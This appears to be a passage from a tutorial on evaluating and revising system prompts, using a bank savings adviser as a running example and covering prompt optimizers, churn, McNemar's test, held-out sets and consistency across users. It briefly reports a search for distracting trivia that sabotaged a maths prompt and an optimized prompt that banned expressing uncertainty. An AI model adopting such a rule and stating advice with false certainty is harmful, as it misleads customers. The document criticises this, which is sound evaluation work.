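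The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far more capable. Among the five, the newer o3-mini already did better than GPT-4o, passing 83.3% of 239 handwritten tests of whether a model sticks to its system prompt, compared with 65.3%. On another test, with at most three precise instructions in the system prompt, o3-mini scored 93.8% and GPT-4o 78.1%. The near-zero results are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would handle 20 simple rules. The multiplication still applies whatever the rates are, and a developer can measure the rates for her own prompt by running it with its first five rules, then ten, then all of them.

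### Taking lines out

A prompt that has only ever grown probably contains lines that do nothing. To find them, the developer removes one line at a time, reruns all the cases and puts the line back. For the adviser's five lines that means five more rounds of 200 replies. The results might look like this, with each figure giving the number of replies out of 200 that meet the requirement:

| Version | Asks about debts first | Puts card debt first | Within 150 words | Recommends no particular investment |
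|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five lines | 189 | 186 | 183 | 200 |
| Without line 1 (role, plain English, length) | 190 | 185 | 64 | 200 |
| Without line 2 (ask about debts) | 92 | 171 | 188 | 200 |
| Without line 3 (card first, then savings) | 187 | 118 | 186 | 200 |
| Without line 4 (no shares, funds or crypto) | 190 | 187 | 184 | 196 |
| Without line 5 (same advice for everyone) | 188 | 187 | 185 | 200 |

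Removing line 5 makes no more difference than chance would, so she can delete it. This is expected, because the line tells the model to match conversations it can't see.

Before she deletes a line, she needs enough cases that it applies to. Line 4 also looks nearly useless, since only four replies go wrong without it. But if just two of the 40 cases mention shares or cryptocurrencies, the line prevents a failure in four of the ten replies to those cases.

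Two lines can also have overlapping effects. The instruction in line 3 that card debt comes first can lead the model to ask about debts even without line 2, and in this example it does so in 92 replies. If two lines overlap completely, removing either one changes nothing, so a careless developer might delete both. She should therefore delete one, rerun all the tests, and only then try deleting the next. Testing every pair is practical for five lines, which form ten pairs, but 30 lines form 435.

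Lines that seem harmless deserve the same test. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for additions that would damage a prompt for competition mathematics without contradicting it. The program inserted trivia: honey never spoils, the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long, dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer. Nobody reading the prompt would have guessed that the trivia did so much damage. A stray remark will rarely do as much, because the program was searching for the most harmful wording it could find.

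### Programs that revise prompts

The same program normally searches for improvements. It is a prompt optimizer, which automates the cycle of testing, revising and selecting. Most optimizers follow some version of this procedure:

```
put the first draft on a list and score it on the tuning set
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a prompt from the list
    run it on some of the test cases
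    give a model the results and ask it for a revised prompt
    score the revised prompt
    if it does well enough, add it to the list
return the prompt with the best score
```

Optimizers differ mainly in what they show the revising model and which prompts they keep. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) describes the early ones, APE and OPRO, as using the model purely to generate prompts. APE samples many instructions and keeps those that score highest. OPRO also shows the model earlier prompts with their scores, but not which replies went wrong. TextGrad, from 2024, has a model criticise the failures in writing, then revises the prompt to address the criticism. DSPy, a framework for products that make several model calls, adjusts the prompts for all the calls to improve the final result. It can add worked examples as well as instructions.

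GEPA, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues built, combines written feedback with an unusual way of choosing which prompt to revise next. The bank's developer would give it her first draft, her test cases, a scoring function and a limit on the number of runs. It splits the cases in two, one part for finding failures and the other for comparing prompts. Each round then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its list and runs it on a small batch from the first part.
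2. It collects the full transcripts, with any reasoning the model wrote, and adds comments from the scoring function, such as "recommended an ISA before asking about debts" or "162 words".
3. A model reads all this, works out which instructions caused the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the score hasn't improved, it drops the revision.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the revised prompt on every case in the second part and adds it to the list.

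The comments in the second step explain much of the difference from OPRO. A score of 0 shows only that a reply failed, while a comment such as "162 words" also shows the revising model what to fix. When Kawamura and colleagues let their tool revise prompts automatically, four of five simple workflows scored higher than the best-known reference, a set of repeat runs with no revision. The fifth, which solved word problems, did not improve because its score lacked this kind of detail, giving almost no credit for a partly correct solution.

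To pick a prompt in the first step, the obvious choice is the one with the best average. GEPA instead looks for prompts that lead on individual cases. Suppose four versions of the adviser's prompt have these pass rates on four cases:

| Version | Yes-or-no question | Holiday savings | Debt noted in memory | Question about crypto | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
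| B | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 65% |

Version A leads on two cases, B and C on one each, and D on none. GEPA excludes D and picks among the others in proportion to the number of cases they lead, so A has a one-in-two chance and B and C each have one in four. It also excludes any version that another matches or beats on every case. B has a poor average, but something in its wording handles yes-or-no questions. Revising B may keep that wording while fixing the rest, whereas a program that always revised A would never build on it.

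Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on four tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3 8B. The average score without optimization was 48.8. Always revising the best prompt raised it to 54.9, revising prompts from the top four to 54.0, and GEPA's rule to 61.3. On a test of following precise instructions, always revising the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

### When automatic revision helps

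The full results for GEPA cover six tasks and two models:

| Task | Qwen3 8B, before and after | GPT-4.1 Mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
| Using an outside model without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
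| Other mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
| Average | 45.2 → 54.9 | 53.0 → 65.2 |

These scores come from questions the optimizer hadn't used. The gains are large on average but vary across tasks. Both models gained least on following precise instructions, the task closest to what the bank and the games company want from a system prompt.

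The largest gain, 31 points, started from a very bare prompt. Its only instruction for the second of two document searches was to take the question and a summary and produce a query. GEPA turned this into a page of advice, which explained that the second search should look for what the first had missed. In the new prompt's example, the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the model should search for the region. If the developer had explained the task properly at the start, the optimizer would have had less to improve.

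In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report far less encouraging results from other optimizers. They tested six methods, including APE, OPRO and a DSPy-style one but not GEPA, on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each method three times per task, for a total of 72 runs. Each run had 20 training questions and tried about 100 prompts, and the researchers scored the best prompt on 100 new questions. In 49% of the runs, the optimized prompt did worse than the plain prompt it was supposed to improve.

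Yet on one of the four tasks, HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the plain prompt on average, the best by 6.8 points (68.0 to 74.8). If all 18 runs on that task were gains, as the averages suggest, then most of the runs on the other three tasks (about 35 of 54) were losses, although the average losses were under one point.

In HelpSteer2, the model must evaluate text against a structured set of criteria and answer in JSON, a standard data format. Claude Haiku could do this well but wrote ordinary prose unless it was told to use the structure. Every method that scored about 74 or more produced a prompt with that instruction. The other tasks accepted free-form answers, and no prompt could make those much better than they already were. According to Zhang and colleagues, the methods succeed when there is something the model "can but doesn't" do. This depends on the model as well as the task. With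 Amazon's cheaper Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved on the plain prompt for HelpSteer2.

By this standard, the first draft of the adviser's prompt already includes the easy improvements. A model can ask about debts before recommending an account but usually wouldn't without line 2, so the developer got most of that improvement by writing the line. An optimizer that starts from her prompt has to find improvements she missed.

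Zhang and colleagues recommend an inexpensive check before optimization: writing 10 to 20 alternative prompts, running them on 20 new questions, and going ahead only if the best one beats the current prompt by more than two points. This check separated the one success from the three failures in their data, but four tasks is a small sample, and the threshold suits tests with finely graded scores. With 20 pass-or-fail cases, a single lucky reply adds five points, and luck will nearly always have raised the score of the best of 20 prompts. The bank's developer would need several hundred replies per prompt for the same check.

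The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. GEPA's tasks mostly had definite right answers and detailed feedback, its starting prompts were bare, and it used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task with Qwen3 8B. The six methods in the other study had to choose among 100 prompts based on their scores on 20 questions, and Zhang and colleagues blame much of the failure on noise in those scores. They also argue that 20 questions is what most developers have, which is fair because many first test sets are about that size.

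Small test sets may be a problem for GEPA too. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) tested its own implementation of GEPA, using 30 arithmetic problems to revise the prompt. GPT-4o mini solved 62.4% of new problems with the plain prompt and only 34.0% with GEPA's revisions, while a fixed instruction to reason step by step got 68.0%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a small single-author study of an old model, and Singh acknowledges that some of the reported training scores are impossible with 30 problems. On a second set of problems, GEPA's revisions made no difference.

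Better evidence for GEPA comes from Singhal and colleagues, who have a competing method. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the revising model, GEPA raised accuracy on a test of deductive logic from 48.4% to 65.5%, the best result of any method they tried, including their own.

### Asking a model to improve its own prompt

Many developers skip the optimizer and paste their prompt into a chatbot, along with a few failures, and ask for a better version. Singhal and colleagues tested how well this works. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each read ten transcripts, marked right or wrong, of another model attempting puzzles and reasoning problems, then wrote a prompt to help that other model do better. Each model did this ten times. The researchers ran the new prompts, then gave each one back to the model that wrote it, along with fresh transcripts, and asked for a revision.

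The first prompts often helped substantially, but revising them added little. Almost every model gained less than three points on every benchmark from revising its own prompts. The exception was a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which gained about nine points on block-stacking puzzles, where its first prompts had been weak. In the simulated rounds of moderation, most of the gain also came early, from the first revision.

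The prompts could have been better. In another experiment, all the models revised the same ten prompts for a set of logic puzzles. The leading models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved them by 2.8 and 2.0 points, while a version of the small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to write prompts improved them by 9.6.

These figures are averages over all ten revisions. An optimizer would have tested each revision and discarded the ones that did worse. On the logic test, prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single attempt averaged 59.6%, while GEPA reached 65.5% with the same model. A developer who asks a chatbot for help can get some of this benefit by requesting ten revisions instead of one and running them all on her test cases.

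She should also read the winning prompt before she uses it. One prompt from the training of Singhal and colleagues' model includes a rule that the model solving the problems is "strictly forbidden from using words or phrases indicating uncertainty", and lists "I think", "probably" and "maybe" among the banned expressions. Admitting doubt earns no marks on puzzles with a single right answer, so the score did not discourage the rule. In the savings adviser, the same rule could turn "this account probably suits you" into "this account suits you", and the reply would still meet every requirement on the developer's list.

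## Deciding whether a revised prompt is better

Suppose the bank's developer has expanded her test set to 100 cases. She adds a line to the adviser's prompt, and the number of cases that pass rises from 80 to 82. The new line may have fixed two failing cases and changed nothing else, or it may have fixed ten and broken eight. The pass rate is 82% either way, but if the line broke eight cases, it made the advice worse for almost as many customers as it helped.

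### Recoveries, regressions and churn

A recovery is a test case that failed before a revision and passes after it, and a regression is one that passed before and fails after. The pass rate reflects only the net change, which is recoveries minus regressions. Churn is recoveries plus regressions. A revision that fixes two cases and breaks none has the same net change as one that fixes ten and breaks eight, but the first has a churn of two and the second a churn of 18.

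Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted these changes in prompts that a program had revised. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts of two small OpenAI models in up to three rounds, with 40 to 90 cases per task to learn from. Three of the tasks also featured in the GEPA results: competition mathematics (AIME), privacy (PUPA) and precise instructions (IFBench). The others were deciding whether courtroom evidence is hearsay and answering multiple-choice exams in six subjects (MMLU). The researchers then ran the original and final prompts on questions that GPT-5 had not seen:

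| Task | Model | Questions | Accuracy, before and after | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 53.3% → 50.0% | 3 | 4 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 55.3% → 65.8% | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 40.5% → 45.2% | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 42.9% → 66.7% | 12 | 2 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 |
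| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 81.0% → 83.3% | 17 | 8 |

In five of the nine rows, the number of answers that switched between right and wrong was at least five times the net change in right answers. On the hearsay task, GPT-4.1 Mini got one more question right than before, but 7 of its 49 answers had changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong.

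Some churn has nothing to do with the revision. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 IFBench questions, one result changed, compared with ten after GPT-5's revision for the same model. However, they had set the temperature to zero, whereas the savings adviser samples its replies. The adviser failed in 12% of runs on the original 40 cases. If every case failed equally often, each would have a 21% chance (2 × 0.88 × 0.12) of giving different results in two runs, so about eight of the 40 would change. The developer can estimate this churn by running the old prompt twice.

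Mitra and Mahmud's program also tells GPT-5 which cases its last revision fixed and broke. In a comparison on the hearsay task, with only five runs each way, this information reduced churn on the training cases from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. But accuracy on new questions fell about as much with the information (5.3 points) as without it (5.7 points). The main benefit of low churn may be that the developer has fewer changed cases to read.

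She should read the regressions in any case, because some failures are more serious than others. Suppose a revision trims ten replies from 155 words to 150 but leads two customers to start saving before they clear their credit cards. The bank would be better off without that revision, even though it has a net gain of eight.

### McNemar's test

A net gain can also be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test (1947), which ignores cases whose result stayed the same, since they don't favour either prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a recovery as a regression. The test gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

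On IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini had 12 recoveries and 2 regressions. If neither prompt were better, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses have 2^14 = 16,384 possible outcomes. Of these, 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 have at most two tails and another 106 have at most two heads. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about once in 77 tries (p = 212 / 16,384 = 0.013), so the new prompt is probably better.

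On MMLU, GPT-4o mini had 31 recoveries and 23 regressions (p = 0.34), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revisions may still have had an effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the two-point net gain runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.7. The counts pool six subjects, each with its own prompt, so they don't show whether any one prompt improved.

Neither version of the bank's two-point gain would be significant under this test at the conventional threshold of 0.05. Ten recoveries against eight regressions give p = 0.81, and two against none give p = 0.5. With fewer than six changed cases, p can't fall below 0.05 even if every change is a recovery.

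High churn makes a real gain harder to detect. If a revision improves the adviser by two percentage points, with recoveries in 8% of cases and regressions in 6%, the developer would need about 2,700 cases to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the same gain came from recoveries in 3% of cases and regressions in 1%, she would need about 800. Most developers have fewer than 800 cases, so they can't confirm most small improvements. They may still prefer the new wording because it is shorter or clearer, which they can judge without a test.

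### How revision uses up a test set

McNemar's test assumes that the developer picked the two prompts before she saw their scores. Usually she has tried many prompts and is testing the one that scored highest. That score is partly luck, and the more prompts she tries, the more luck inflates it.

Suppose she writes 20 prompts that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 100 cases with independent errors. A single score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average, but the prompt that earned it will serve her customers no better than the others. With 40 cases the best score would average 91%, and with 1,000 cases it would average 82%.

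Real scores inflate less than this, because prompts tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same hard ones. If three quarters of the variance in the scores is common to all 20 prompts, the expected inflation falls by about half. Prompts also differ in quality, so the winner is often better than average as well as lucky, but its score doesn't show how much of its lead comes from quality and how much from luck.

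A small tuning set can miss a real difference between two revisions. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a program revised the prompts of three model judges that decide together whether evidence supports a claim. Two of the revised versions each got 16 of 24 tuning cases right. On 120 new cases, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original prompts, so one revision had helped and the other had probably done harm. The eight-point difference between them is unlikely to be chance, because the better version was right in every case that the worse one was, and in ten more (p = 0.002).

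The better version also fixed seven of the original's failures on the new cases and caused no new ones (p = 0.016). But it was the best of seven alternatives that Ji tested on those cases. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for this, multiplies p by the number of alternatives, which gives 0.11. Rerunning the original prompts also moved their score by about 3.3 points, more than half the apparent gain of 5.8. A replication then found a gain of 5.0 points (p = 0.031). Ji still calls the revision exploratory, which seems slightly harsh, since the replication tested a version that had already been chosen.

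*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The agent searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The optimizer GEPA learned from 24 questions and chose among seven prompts, including the original, by their scores on 24 other questions. The chosen prompt raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.202 on the questions used to choose it. On 500 new questions about topics absent from both earlier sets, it raised the score by 0.079. The new prompt was better than the original, but the scores used to choose it overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6.

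Churn was high here too, with 287 of the 500 questions improving and 147 getting worse. Many of the largest losses occurred because the new prompt told the agent to put its answer first, which sometimes led it to commit to a wrong answer where it used to hedge.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated tuning score to choosing among noisy scores on so few questions, rather than to the list of training answers that made up nearly half of the winning prompt. The list could hardly have helped on the questions that GEPA used to choose the winner, because they shared no topics with the training questions. Even on the training questions, the winning prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. They also ran the whole procedure three times, and the gap between the tuning gain and the gain on new questions was 0.123, 0.160 and 0.034. Chance is more likely than a memorised list to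 produce that much variation.

Choosing among candidate prompts more carefully may help a little. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 30 cases to choose among about ten candidates. Their program draws 20 random samples from the 30 cases, allowing repeats, and keeps the prompt that wins most often. When they generated more varied candidates without this step, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. This is weak evidence, because a score on their 500 test questions has a margin of error of about 3.8 points. Resampling also provides no information about customers whose questions resemble none of the 30 cases.

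### Held-out sets

A better remedy is a held-out set, which the developer puts aside before she starts revising and uses only for the final judgement. A prompt that won on the tuning set by luck will not have that advantage on new cases.

Mitra and Mahmud's program produced 17 revised prompts, counting each MMLU subject separately. On average, these gained 7.9 points on the cases it used for tuning but only 5.2 on the held-out questions. Twelve improved on the tuning cases, but three of those did worse on the held-out questions, by one question each. The tuning result was most misleading for GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay task, where accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the 25 tuning cases but only from 71% to 73% on the 49 held-out questions, a gain of one question.

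A held-out set gives a fair test only if it isn't used to revise the prompt. In a separate experiment on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud let the program read 64 test questions while it revised the prompt. It then got 61 of them right (95.3%), compared with 47 (73.4%) when it had not seen them. A developer does a milder version of the same thing if she changes the prompt because she dislikes its result on the held-out set. Those cases have then become tuning cases, and she needs new ones for the next final judgement.

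She also has to keep near-duplicates together. If five of her cases reword the same question about ISAs and she puts three in the tuning set and two in the held-out set, a rule written for the three will also pass on the other two. Lumer and colleagues avoided this by assigning each topic to a single set.

Even an untouched held-out set can miss overfitting if it comes from the same source as the tuning set. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimizers accumulate narrow rules that fit the cases they are tuned on. In an object-counting task, "list each item before you count" is useful for almost any input, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when there are tomatoes. If tomatoes are common in both sets, the narrow rule will seem useful in both.

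Fu and colleagues tested prompts on tasks that differed from the ones used in tuning, such as logic puzzles with five and seven objects after tuning on puzzles with three. With the small model Phi-3.5 Mini, prompts from the optimizer REVOLVE scored lower on all six new tasks than a plain instruction to think step by step, by up to 13.6 points. This may be partly because the optimizer had tuned the prompts on a different model. But with Llama 3.1, REVOLVE's prompt beat the plain instruction by 17 points on one of the tasks. So an optimized prompt can work on new kinds of input, but a score on the old kind is poor evidence that it will.

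The bank would be wise to add a third group of cases from a different source, such as questions from branch staff if the other cases all came from the website.

### What a clean test can guarantee

Suppose the developer settles on a prompt and runs it once on 300 new cases, which she has drawn at random from real conversations. None fails. As with the twenty clean runs that supported a claim of "at most 14%", she looks for the failure rate, p, at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. The chance that all n cases pass is (1 − p)^n, so for 300 cases:

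(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

She can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. It may be far lower or even zero, but 300 cases can't show that. For any test with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that this allows in a million conversations |
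|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 149 | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bank's claim of "at most 2%" requires 149 cases with no failures. If one of the 149 fails, the limit rises to 3.1%, and the developer can't restore the 2% limit by fixing the prompt and rerunning the failed case. The revised prompt must pass 149 new cases. Alternatively, she can plan from the start to run 236 cases, which support a 2% limit even if one fails.

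These limits assume that the judge model catches every failure. If it misses one in five, the limit for 300 cases with no detected failures rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

Even the result in the last row of the table would not guarantee that Pruitt never speaks. If he stayed silent in three million test stories, he could still speak at a rate of one in a million, which would be about ten sessions in ten million.

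### Repeated runs of one case

Running 30 test cases ten times each produces 300 replies but much less information than running 300 different cases once each, because runs of the same case tend to pass or fail together.

In an extreme case, the adviser might always fail when a customer's debts are in a partner's name, which happens in 5% of conversations, and never fail otherwise. The chance that none of 30 random cases involves such a debt is 0.95^30, or 21%. If none does, all 300 runs will pass, and the developer will claim a failure rate of at most 1% when the true rate is 5%. With 300 different cases, the chance of missing the problem would be about one in five million. If all 30 of her cases pass, she can safely claim only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, however often she runs each one.

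Most failures are less regular than this, so repeated runs do add something. Statisticians measure how much with a correlation, ρ, between runs of the same case. It is 1 if every run of a case gives the same result, and 0 if knowing one result is no help in predicting another. With m runs per case, a total of N runs is worth about this many independent cases:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The developer's first test set had 40 cases with five runs each, and 24 of the 200 replies failed. If ρ is 0.5, those 200 replies give about as much information as 67 independent ones. The failure rate is still 12%, but its margin of error is about 7.8 points rather than the 4.5 she would calculate if all 200 replies were independent.

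She can calculate the margin without knowing ρ. A program can draw 40 cases at random from her 40, allowing repeats and keeping all five runs of each, and calculate the failure rate. If it does this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the rates gives an approximate confidence interval. Ji used this method, called a cluster bootstrap, because the three judges had assessed each example six times, in different speaking orders.

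Different cases can form clusters too. Lumer and colleagues calculated their confidence interval as if their 500 questions were independent, but the questions covered only 254 topics. The result doesn't depend on that assumption, because 166 topics improved and 80 got worse, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

Repeated runs are still useful while the developer is revising, because they show whether a case always fails or only sometimes fails, and she needs to know that before she changes the prompt. To estimate how often customers will get bad advice, she should spend the same money on more cases instead.

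### Formal bounds for prompts

The limit of 1% applies to one prompt that the developer chose before she saw the 300 cases. If she runs 20 prompts on those cases and picks one with no failures, she has had 20 chances to find one that passed by luck. To allow for this, she can divide the 5% by 20 and solve (1 − p)^300 = 0.0025. The limit rises to 2%, and it holds for whichever prompt she picks, as long as she wrote all 20 before looking at the results.

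*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general procedure. The developer supplies a list of candidate prompts, a test set and a score for each reply, with higher scores for worse replies. She also chooses the highest risk she will accept, α, and the probability she will tolerate that the guarantee is wrong, δ. The procedure calculates an upper limit on each prompt's risk, corrected for the number of tests, and returns the prompts whose limits are below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it returns has a true risk of at most α. If no prompt qualifies, it returns an empty list, and the developer has to improve the prompts or the model.

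Two prompts may have similar average scores even though one occasionally produces a terrible reply. Besides the average, "risk" can mean the score that all but the worst 5% of replies stay below (where higher is worse), the average score among those worst replies, or a measure of how unevenly users are affected by bad replies.

Zollo and colleagues tried this on a chatbot with 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 user requests. They required that at least 92.5% of replies score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, with 95% confidence. The prompt that produced the most helpful replies on average failed this requirement on new requests, and with it the chatbot answered a user who wanted to sabotage a roller coaster. Their procedure chose a prompt with slightly different wording that met the requirement, and with that prompt the chatbot refused the same request. The guarantee covers only 92.5% of replies,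 so in a product that sends 10,000 replies a day, it sets no limit on how toxic 750 of them can be.

The procedure needs a list of prompts that the developer fixed in advance. Someone who reads failures and rewrites the prompt has no such list, because she could have written almost anything. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, deal with this by using a type of guarantee called a PAC-Bayes bound. Rather than dividing δ equally among 20 prompts, it in effect divides δ among all possible prompts, giving each a share equal to the probability, P, that a language model assigns to its text. In its standard form, the bound for a prompt tuned on m cases is:

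true error ≤ tuning error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

The penalty is small for a short, natural prompt, which has a relatively high P, and large for a long prompt full of special conditions, which has a tiny P. This difference reflects the ordinary suspicion that someone with enough freedom can write a prompt to fit any 100 cases. The guarantee fails if the probabilities depend on the cases used in the bound.

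Madras and colleagues tested the idea on hate speech detection with 150 to 300 examples. Given a one-line description of the task, their model assigned the prompt "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about one in 36 million. It assigned about one in 10^36 to a much longer prompt that lists race, religion and other characteristics. The program had tuned the long prompt purely for accuracy, and its error rate was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on new ones. The short prompt came from a search for the lowest bound, and its error rate was 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on new ones. The difference on new examples could be due to chance.

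At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the short prompt's error rate was 46.8%, more than four times the actual rate. The long prompt's bound was above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that even their best bound may be too loose to use, but they consider it progress because such bounds are often above 100%.

The bank's developer can get a much lower limit on the failure rate by using new test cases. Suppose her prompt is as improbable as the long one and has no failures on the 300 cases she used to tune it. Sharing out the 5% in the same way gives a limit of about 25%. If she instead runs the finished prompt on 300 new cases and sees no failures, the limit is 1%.

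All these guarantees assume that the test cases and future conversations are random draws from the same population, and that the model, its settings and the scoring method stay the same. But customers' questions change over the year. A test set from November will contain few of the hurried questions that arrive in March, just before the British tax year ends and unused ISA allowances expire.

Zollo and colleagues offer a partial solution for a developer who has some of the new questions but no scores for the replies. Their method gives more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones, and allows for uncertainty in the weights. They tested it by moving from ordinary chatbot requests to requests that people had written to provoke harmful replies. The true median toxicity for the hostile requests was 0.00083, above the original limit of 0.00078, so the guarantee had failed. The adjusted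 limit of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the true value. The method also assumes that the same request would get the same score in either population, and it can't help with kinds of question that the old cases don't contain.

Even a valid guarantee limits only the failure rate across all conversations, not the risk to a particular customer. If the adviser fails in 1% of conversations, the failures may be spread at random, or they may all involve customers who describe their debts in a particular way. Those customers would get bad advice every time, and the bank's claim of "at most 2%" would still be true.

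## Testing whether different users get the same advice

The bank's developer can know her adviser's overall failure rate without knowing whether two customers in the same position get the same advice. Take two people who each have £5,000 to save and owe £2,000 on a credit card. If the adviser tells one to clear the card and the other to open an ISA, the difference may come from any of these:

| Cause | Can a revised prompt reduce it? | Test |
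|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Partly, by leaving fewer choices open | Run one message many times |
| Load on the server | No | Run one message many times at a temperature of zero |
| Wording | Partly, by making the adviser collect the same facts from everyone | Put the same facts in different words |
| What customers say about themselves | Partly, by stating which details matter and when to ask about them | Change one detail |
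| Stored memory | Partly, by stating how to treat old notes | Send one message with different notes |

To tell these apart, she changes one part of the input, keeps the rest fixed, and runs each version several times, because sampling alone will produce some differences. Suppose the adviser recommends paying off the card first in 18 of 20 runs when a customer writes "Where should I put £5,000? I owe £2,000 on a card", but in only 12 of 20 when the message is "got 5k spare, 2k on the card, is an ISA worth it". If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time, so she can't yet conclude that the wording caused it. With the same rates over 40 runs each, that probability would fall below 1%. Repeating one case adds little to an estimate of the overall failure rate, but it is the right way to compare two particular messages.

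### Sampling and server load

A revision can reduce the effect of sampling by settling questions that the old prompt left open. Line 3 of the adviser's prompt settles whether debts or savings come first. No line mentions ISAs, so the adviser may recommend one in some runs and not in others. The developer could also lower the temperature, which is a setting outside the prompt.

A commercial service can give different replies to the same message even at a temperature of zero, when the program always picks the most likely token. This happens mainly because the number of other people using the server keeps changing, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

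Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up its sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

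Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a separate test with a smaller model.

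In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS, a group that develops software for running models, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses, especially if the model reasons at length before it answers.

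No system prompt can prevent these rounding differences, but the bank has little reason to worry about them. They change the probabilities by tiny amounts, and the adviser draws its tokens at random anyway. They matter more for testing, because a developer who sets the temperature to zero can't assume that every changed result comes from her revision. Even a perfectly repeatable server could give different advice to two customers who describe the same finances in different words.

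### Wording and identity

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, measured how much advice depends on what people write. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. Then they gave these texts to GPT-5.2, changing details such as age and income to fit simulated people at each stage of life. The model recommended putting a larger share of savings into stocks when a man had written the request than when a woman had.

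To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". When requests by men and women carried the same label, about two thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds remained, so that part came from differences in what they had written. The other third came from the label. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

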